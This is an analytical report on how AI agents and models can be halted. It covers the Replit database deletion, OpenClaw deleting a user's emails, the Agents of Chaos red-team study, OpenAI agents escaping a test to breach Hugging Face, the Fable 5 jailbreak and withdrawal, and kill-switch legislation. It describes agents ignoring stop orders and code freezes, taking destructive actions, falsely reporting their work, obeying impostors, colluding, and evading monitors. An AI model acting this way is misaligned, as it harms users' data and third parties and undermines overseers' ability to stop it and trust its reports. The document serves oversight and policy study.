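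The rules treat staffing similarly. A company must explain how it decides how many remote assistants to have available, but the rules set no minimum number per hundred cars. The 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency officials but not to the requests from cars that caused Waymo's backlog. A company could therefore answer the fire department promptly while hundreds of its cars waited for help.

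A major earthquake could damage mobile networks, knock out traffic lights and start fires in the same hour. Officials would then need to clear streets, but their geofencing messages might not reach the company, or the company's instructions might not reach the cars. A manual override would still let a firefighter move a car, but the law does not require manufacturers to install one.

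## Workplace agents that could not be halted in time

Someone who uses an AI agent for office work may be able to control it only through a chat window, whereas California requires driverless taxi companies to answer an emergency official's call within 30 seconds. In two incidents, orders typed in the chat did not prevent damage. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. In February 2026, OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, deleted hundreds of emails while its user was telling it to stop.

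In both incidents, the user could not stop the agent in time, although neither user is known to have had a legal duty to do so. An employer that had such a duty and relied on the same chat window could not have met it.

### Replit's coding agent, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. He was trying out "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an agent writes it. Replit supplied both the agent and the database of business contacts behind Lemkin's app, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog.

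*Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (AI Incident Database, 2025) reports that Lemkin had told Replit's agent not to change any code without permission. He had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). He then ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing until he lifted it. On the ninth day of the project, he discovered that the agent had deleted the production database.

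Lemkin had tried to stop the agent in advance by ordering a code freeze. He could not interrupt the deletion because he learned of it afterwards. But he had already seen the agent ignore similar orders. In a post of 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, he wrote that he had been excited to get back to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes".

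The agent told Lemkin it could not undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback feature that returns a project, including its database, to an earlier version. Replit did recover the data. Lemkin also said the agent had produced false reports and invented user data. Such output can lengthen the time to stop, because a user who trusts it does not know that anything is wrong.

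The agent had also made unauthorised changes and invented data before the deletion. Tom's Hardware reports that during that earlier period the agent wrote an apology email at Lemkin's request, which he said contained lies or half-truths. Replit's chief executive apologised after the deletion. His apology matters more than the agent's because the company can change what its agent can do. Replit provided both the agent and the database, so it could in principle have set the database to refuse all changes until Lemkin lifted the freeze. That would have protected the data whatever the model produced.

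### OpenClaw and the deleted emails, February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems act as people intend. She installed OpenClaw, a free, open-source program, on a Mac mini and gave it access to her email. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the software had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, which led her to trust it with small tasks.

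Meta's safety director told an OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting emails from her real inbox without asking. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the number of deleted emails in the hundreds, while Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* reports that she lost the entire inbox.

Yue noticed the problem as it was happening and messaged the agent to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote on 23 February. She had to run to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". She noticed the problem and decided to act almost immediately, but reaching the machine took time. In the Replit incident, Lemkin detected the problem too late for even a perfect stop button to help.

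Yue did not say in that post whether she recovered any emails. The agent apologised and promised that "It won't happen again", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. A promise does not change an agent's permissions, and even if OpenClaw saved it in memory, it would be another written instruction like the kind the agent had just failed to follow. PC Gamer blamed "a rookie error" in its headline. Yue had chosen the software, installed it and granted the access herself, so she had no service provider like Replit to answer for the result.

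### Why a typed "stop" can fail

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw's code as it stood in the month of Yue's accident. A program called the gateway runs on the user's computer and connects to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. When the user sends a message, the gateway combines it with the chat history and a description of the tools the agent may use, then passes everything to a language model.

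A typed "stop" takes the same route, so it works only if the gateway delivers it before the next deletion and the model then requests no more deletions. In experiments that Perez discusses, models did not always comply with shutdown instructions.

An instruction can also be lost during a long task. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it may compress older material. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that compression can lose important constraints, and that users may need to repeat critical instructions. This could explain why the instruction "confirm before acting" worked on Yue's test inbox but failed on her real one, if the real one contained far more text.

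Even a model that agrees to stop may be unable to halt the program that runs it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break OpenClaw agents. Each agent ran on its own isolated virtual machine, and people could reach it by email and through the chat service Discord. During an argument with a researcher, one agent, Ash, announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but it then replied each time someone new addressed it because it had no way to block incoming messages.

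Ending the gateway's process or revoking the agent's credentials avoids these problems. Yue might have been able to revoke the credentials from her phone, since many email services let users cancel an app's access in their account settings. If she had given the agent her password instead, she would have needed to change it and end any session still logged in.

A developer can also make the chat window more reliable. The gateway could recognise a fixed stop command and end the task without sending the command to the model. Similarly, it could hold every deletion until the user presses a button, so the model cannot skip the confirmation by ignoring an instruction.

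### Stop orders from the wrong person

A stop mechanism that anyone can use creates the opposite problem. Ash also obeyed a researcher in the study who had copied its owner's display name. Shapira and colleagues report that his first attempt failed. He made it in the channel where Ash had already refused his requests, and Ash checked his permanent user ID, found that it did not match the owner's, and refused again.

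The researcher then opened a private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there and accepted him as the owner. It then deleted files for him that held its memory and tool settings. According to the paper's summary of the case, Ash also complied with his order to shut down, but the screenshot of that exchange shows it only starting to prepare.

An unauthorised order can also come from another agent. A different researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a written "constitution" that the researcher could still edit. He added a holiday called "Agents' Security Test Day", on which Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. When someone reminded Ash of the date, it tried to get another agent, Flux, to shut down by sending it a manipulative email.

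The study shows that these failures can happen but does not measure how often. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded. One success can be enough for an attacker to interrupt a company's work or destroy the records the company would need to investigate.

A stop order therefore needs authentication, a check that the person giving it is who they claim to be. The researchers suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's standing instructions. This would help on Discord, but other services may have no such ID, and the model would still be doing the check. A separate program would be a stronger check, since it could require a cryptographic key or a code from the owner's phone before carrying out the order.

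Authentication slows the response to an emergency. An organisation could let any employee pause an agent and require proof of identity only to delete its files, shut it down completely or restart it. A false alarm would then interrupt the work without destroying anything, as long as the task can safely be paused partway through.

Real owners raise false alarms too. In the same study, two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange of messages. Their owner panicked and took Flux down, then found out that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

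### Instructions that outlast the agent

Stopping an agent may not cancel a payment it has already ordered, because a service that has accepted an instruction can carry it out without further contact with the sender. Similarly, if an agent sends an email service a single request to delete 500 messages and the user stops the agent a second later, the service may still delete all 500. The user would have to cancel the request with the email service, if the service allows it.

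Agents can also leave processes running on their own machines. When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file, it started two background scripts and reported "Setup Complete!" Neither script had a stopping condition. Both could keep running without the model, so a chat message ordering Ash to stop would have worked only if Ash had then found and ended both scripts.

| What may continue | Example from *Agents of Chaos* | How to deal with it |
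|---|---|---|
| A script on the agent's machine | The two endless scripts that Ash started | End each script on that machine |
| A scheduled job | A job that Flux set up to check for messages from Ash indefinitely | Delete the job from the scheduler |
| An exchange with another agent | Ash and Flux answered each other for at least nine days | Stop both agents or block the channel between them |
| A delivered message | Ash emailed false accusations about a named person to its full mailing list, on an impostor's orders | Send a correction, because the recipients already have the email |

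A user trying to stop an agent can easily overlook its scheduled jobs. OpenClaw can run these jobs in a separate session from the main conversation, so the model might not see an order to stop from the main chat when a job starts. By default, the gateway also prompts each agent every 30 minutes to look for anything that needs attention. A user who sees a quiet chat window may conclude that the agent has stopped when it is only waiting for the next prompt.

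An agent's own report is weak evidence that it has finished or stopped. The agent Ash claimed to have deleted a confidential email, but it had only wiped the email setup on its own machine. Its owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. To confirm a halt, someone has to check the running processes, the scheduler and the outside services directly.

Those checks should come before a restart. Gulf News recommends that a business decide in advance who may approve a restart, and warns that restarting too early could let unresolved problems continue. Stopping an agent does not undo the changes it has already made to customer records, so staff have to find and correct them. Recovery is easier with a backup that the agent could not reach. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, advises keeping backups on disconnected drives for this reason.

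### The NCSC's advice on emergency controls

On 20 August 2026, the NCSC published interim advice on agents, which it plans to replace with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) reports that the interim advice followed tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The advice is for businesses and public bodies of any size that build the environments in which agents work.

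It tells organisations that they should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately. Besides ending the agent's process, it recommends cutting off the agent's access to the network and to the model. Without the model, the agent can make no new decisions, but a script it has already started can continue. Cutting off the network stops that script from reaching outside services, though the script can still delete files on its own machine.

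The NCSC also warns organisations not to "rely on prompting alone", as Lemkin did with his freeze. It distinguishes agents whose actions a person approves beforehand from agents that a person monitors and can interrupt. Yue meant to approve each action, but when the agent stopped asking, she could only monitor it and could not interrupt it from where she was.

Several other recommendations prepare for a halt before anything goes wrong:

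- Give each agent its own identity, so that the organisation can cancel the agent's access without locking out an employee whose account it shares.
- Use credentials that expire quickly. If nobody notices a problem, the agent still loses access when they run out.
- Where possible, have a separate program add credentials to the agent's requests, so that the agent never holds them. Closing that program then cuts off the access.
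- Protect the logs from alteration. Investigators can use them to find instructions that the agent sent before the halt.
- Begin with experiments during office hours, when staff are present to intervene, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

A drawback of short-lived credentials is that someone or something must renew them when an agent is on a long task. If renewal is automatic and unconditional, the agent can keep its access indefinitely, and the expiry date offers little protection.

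Earlier NCSC guidance said that organisations should settle who can stop an agent before they deploy it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The people responsible should also be "empowered and incentivised to intervene", according to the guidance as reprinted by New Business. An employee who expects blame for interrupting profitable work has a reason to wait, even with the access needed to stop the agent. Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx similarly argues in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* that someone must be able to stop an agent "without a meeting".

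Companies now sell tools for halting agents. CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch, for example, ends an agent's process, prevents it from restarting and cuts its network access. Ariel Parnes of the rival security company Mitiga objects in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that a security team must first detect the problem and identify the right agent. Lemkin's case supports this objection, because he did not know about the deletion until it was over. Yue's case shows that even quick detection is not enough if the user cannot reach the control.

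The NCSC's advice specifies what an organisation should be able to do, but it is not binding and sets no penalty. A company that hires an agent service could make parts of the advice enforceable by contract, requiring the vendor to provide a way to halt the agent that works from outside the model, checks who is giving the order and lists any work still running. The company would then have a claim against a vendor whose only emergency control was a message to the agent.

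## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI owned the computers its agents ran on in July 2026, so it could end their tests at any time without having to type "stop" into a chat window or ask a vendor for help. The agents still spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI began stopping them only six days after Hugging Face had shut them out.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack flawed software, and they broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. For METR's investigation, two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that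 evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The independent investigators studied the agents' behaviour rather than OpenAI's. OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside their scope, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

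### What each company knew

The times below come from OpenAI's report. The date Hugging Face cut off access comes from Dubach, a blogger who summarised Hugging Face's findings.

| Date (UTC) | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 July | Restarts its cybersecurity tests; agents reach the public internet | — |
| 11 July | Tests continue | Agents enter its live systems |
| 13 July | Agents turn to OpenAI's own research network | Cuts off the agents' access |
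| 16 July | — | Discloses the intrusion without knowing who caused it |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | — |
| 19 July | Receives an alert at 12:03; starts stopping the tests at 17:37 | — |
| 20 July | Finds the connection, tells Hugging Face and blocks new runs of the test | Confirms that it had already replaced two of the stolen credentials |
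| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | — |
| 23–29 July | Shuts down the research model and its relatives | — |

Hugging Face knew an AI agent had attacked it but not which model the agent used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes. Replacing credentials and cutting access protected Hugging Face, but the agents kept running and spent the next six days attacking OpenAI's own research network.

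Each company held part of the evidence. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. On 20 July, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials in files it had preserved from an outside account that the agents used for storage. If OpenAI's staff had deleted those files during cleanup, they might have taken longer to realize that both companies were investigating the same attack.

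California sued OpenAI in November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's report instead puts the company's own alert first, but that alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, and nobody at the company connected it with Hugging Face until the next day.

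### Where the time went

The agents first obtained secret data from Hugging Face's live systems at 04:38 on 11 July. Counting from that moment, the time to stop divides as follows:

- **Detection: eight days and seven hours.** OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 on 19 July.
- **Decision: five and a half hours.** Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets in OpenAI's own storage and created an administrator account.
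- **Effect: between a few hours and ten days.** OpenAI had blocked all new runs of the test by 20 July. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything running on that family of models, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

The last interval shows that the owner of the machines may not know everything that is running on them. Responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

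The whole intrusion fell within the detection interval, and part of the attack may have ended without anyone deciding to end it. METR found that many of the agents' runs cut off early on 12 July and the attack then wound down, but METR could not determine why the runs had ended.

The division looks quite different if the timeline starts in June. In late May, an internal team had already seen an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

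On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal server, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. The leaders who handled the incident did not know how significant the message board was. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet just after midnight.

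Detection came about a day after the takeover of the server on 26 June, and the decision to stop ExploitGym altogether took another 22 days. This count is somewhat too harsh, because the run that triggered the June alert was not one of those that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI did act on 5 July. But OpenAI twice had the chance to keep the test switched off until someone understood what the agents were doing.

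### The duties that applied in July

OpenAI already had an internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, for assessing dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, as well as a plan for responding to AI safety incidents. A group of internal safety leaders oversees the framework, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety practices. These rules named responsible people, but outsiders generally cannot enforce a company's internal policy.

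Regulators may be able to hold OpenAI to its public statements about monitoring. California alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and robust monitoring, then broke its own policies. If a court agrees that those promises misled people, the state can penalise the deception even if no law specifically requires monitoring.

When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, the company agreed to binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). But the state based its lawsuit on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

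Computer-crime law is hard to apply to this case. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, largely punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and OpenAI maintains that no human directed the agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A prosecutor would have to connect the agents' actions to a person's state of mind. Even then, such a law prohibits the intrusion but does not require a developer to monitor its tests or halt them.

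OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so the two companies also had some contractual relationship. A contract claim could compensate Hugging Face for its losses, but only Hugging Face could bring it, and only after the harm. The EU AI Act would probably not have helped either, because it excludes laboratory testing before a system reaches the market. The breach drew attention to the lack of a specific duty, and US lawmakers introduced a bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

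### The Australian Medicare portal

Hugging Face itself detected the breach within days. In an earlier case, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. A hearing followed on 6 October.

The Medicare case also involved a delay between the developer's discovery and its warning to the people affected, which time to stop does not include. Even if OpenAI discovered the access on the last day of August, it took ten days to notify the government. It told Hugging Face the day it found the connection, but by then Hugging Face had already published an account of the attack and the two companies were in contact. An organisation that has noticed nothing has no reason to change its passwords or check its records until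 the developer warns it.

### Pauses and new rules at OpenAI

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "significant cost and delays" to the company's research. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when that account appeared on 26 August.

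OpenAI also attached conditions to the work that resumed. Automated monitors must now read the reasoning that its more capable models write out as they work, in all training and testing that involves tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff let the test continue without fully understanding an alert, whereas the new rule makes pausing the default when they are unsure.

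OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors after the incident to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in it. In October, OpenAI also reported internal agents that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to California's complaint as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

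The new arrangements faced a test on 20 September, when an agent got out of its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports California's allegation that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If that is right, detection was much faster than in July, and the delay now came in deciding how to respond. It is unclear whether the alert was severe enough for the 30-minute rule to apply.

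OpenAI then announced a wider pause, covering all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It is unclear whether that pause was still in force in December. The company is also building tools that would halt all tests of a given type across the company, and a system that would end a test if the staff it pages do not respond. It still aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. OpenAI has promised to settle who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, which would fill the gap that appeared when the tests resumed on 7 July.

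### The inquiries and the lawsuit

Fifteen state attorneys general were the first to act. They wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, demanding that the company preserve all material about the intrusion. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported the letter on 4 August. Preserving evidence matters here because the company under investigation owns the logs that show who knew what.

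In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*) and called its leadership's decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate questions (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). Senators can demand answers and propose laws, but they cannot fine a company.

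The Federal Trade Commission can take a company to court, as it did with Rite Aid. Its inquiry covers several AI companies and is not known to have led to a case over the breach.

The same month, OpenAI and five other technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty. It could help outsiders observe a failure if the auditors have enough access and publish what they find.

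California has gone furthest. Its attorney general opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made 27 of those incidents public. The figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas largely with blog posts and redacted messages.

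OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general's office.

California wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the disputed practices.

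An injunction could matter more than the money, because it could make OpenAI's own rules on monitoring and pausing enforceable in court. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported Bonta's comments later in November, when the case had just begun. By December 2026, no court or regulator was known to have penalised OpenAI or its employees for the breach.

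### A failure of containment or of oversight

There is a good case that containment failed for technical reasons. OpenAI had tested the environment, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown software flaws. When responders closed one route in early July, the agents found another within days. A company cannot write a specific alarm for behaviour it has not imagined, and OpenAI describes this as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking on its own initiative.

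California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards because a test can't measure a model's maximum ability if filters block its attacks. That reason is defensible, but removing the safeguards made monitoring more important. OpenAI ran monitors that read its models' reasoning on much of its other work, but it did not run them on these tests.

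The evidence was often in plain language. One agent that declined to take part wrote that the others' activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking". A working monitor could have alerted a person to a sentence like that while the attack was still going on.

Weak containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why OpenAI took eight days to notice. Its staff were able to stop the tests once they decided to, so the case is closer to missing accountability than to missing capability. OpenAI partly accepts this. It wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post the same day that they "should have".

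The case for missing accountability also has limits. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI could have repaired the server, restarted the tests and run into the same unknown flaws. Stopping would have helped only if someone had used the pause to find out what the agents were doing. In court, the 27 June alert is likely to be some of California's strongest evidence, because OpenAI's staff saw the behaviour and let the test continue. OpenAI can point to the repairs of 5 and 6 July as evidence that it took the danger seriously but misjudged it.

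## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the bills for a shutdown capability

On 12 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Fable 5 stayed offline for more than 18 days.

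Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked requests that might help someone carry out a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

### 12 June 2026

The order followed a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

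On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said they phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time to demand that it take down both models within 90 minutes, but gave no details of the threat. Anthropic did not meet the deadline, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that took effect immediately.

Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute and recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m., so the halt took effect about four and a half hours after the letter arrived. The 90-minute figure came from the earlier phone call, though some later accounts, such as adakonig's *The Wrong Lever*, treat it as the deadline in the written order.

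### The legal basis

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to privately notify one company that it now needs a licence to export something.

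Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two problems with using export law this way. First, one of the provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but his order applied to citizens of every foreign country, including American allies. Second, the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States apply only when someone "releases" it to them. A person who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the model's code or trained parameters.

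The government could reply that a model's answers can also give away the technology. A rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Legion Legaltech, which is not part of Anthropic, challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

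The decision also had little outside review. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on a phone call and said the government had assessed the risks itself, pointing to the department's AI testing centre, CAISI.

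Ten days before the letter, the president had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for developers to show the government their models before release. Perez notes that the section on this system expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

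### Anthropic's objection and the government's answer

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasons for it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that were already known. It also argues that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt almost every new release. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

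Anthropic later tested whether eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the exploit demonstration from Amazon's report. All eight could, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed the Amazon report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system would normally ask.

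A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic did later fix the problem, which gives that criticism some support. But the published evidence supports Anthropic's view of how dangerous the jailbreak was. Officials may also have had secret evidence, in which case outsiders could not judge whether the order was justified.

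### How a partial order became a total one

The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving American citizens and permanent residents, but the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time. A user's location would not be enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. One business account may serve employees of many nationalities, and when a customer builds Fable 5 into its own product, Anthropic may not know who the product's users are.

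Anthropic could shut down the whole system but could not limit the shutdown to what the order required. Europe's trading rules avoid this problem by requiring firms to know which client is behind each trading order. An equivalent control for Fable 5 would mean collecting proof of nationality from up to hundreds of millions of people, which would seriously intrude on their privacy. A driving licence generally would not be sufficient proof. Anthropic had updated its privacy policy earlier in June to let it ask for identity documents in some circumstances, but Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* judged that this was unlikely to bring the model back.

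Screening requests by content was more practical than screening users by nationality. Anthropic eventually trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report for all users. It works in more than 99% of cases and leaves the rest of the model available. If Anthropic had been able to switch off Fable 5's help with software flaws separately, the government could have ordered that on 12 June and left the rest of the model running while the company built the classifier.

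### The staged return

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place and that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Access to Mythos 5 remained limited to approved partners.

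Perez points out that this was a structured reopening, done in stages and based on evidence of a repair, and that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this process. Anthropic had trained the classifier and worked with the government to review it. It also promised officials earlier access to future models and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. But the two sides negotiated these conditions after the models were offline. On 12 June, there was no published standard for what Anthropic had to do to bring them back.

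### The effect on customers

Anthropic's other models kept working, and Fable 5 users could switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The switch was not always automatic. Willison's script received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, so a business's software that requested Fable 5 by name could have stopped working until someone changed the setting. Solender and Curi describe the loss as "deeply jarring" for developers.

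The order also cut off people who were using the models to protect computer systems. Both foreign and American organisations lost Mythos 5, although the government had not meant to cut off the American ones. CEPA, a think tank on relations between America and Europe, argues that a measure meant to prevent cyberattacks instead hurt defenders and angered Europeans. The model that customers got back was more restricted, because the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

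### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would explicitly authorize the government to order a shutdown. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), cited the Hugging Face breach and the "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic. The breach may have drawn attention to the bill, but it did not prompt the drafting. Lieu's copy of the text is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

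The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, applies to a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in total from the system in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget expected few companies to reach the revenue threshold.

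The revenue condition depends on past revenue, so a new company could release a very powerful first model and have no duties under the bill until the following year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close this gap when updating the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would write the detailed rules.

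**What the company must be able to do.** The Secretary must require each covered company to maintain the technical means to:

- stop the system from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The third item comes closest to what Anthropic lacked in June. A duty to suspend a "use pattern" could cover requests that use a known jailbreak, though it would not have helped the company sort users by nationality.

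The bill also lists milder measures, such as slowing the system down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving dependent services to an earlier version. Lieu's office presents the ability to slow a system as a requirement for developers, but the bill only requires the Secretary to consider making these measures compulsory. A future Secretary could therefore leave them out.

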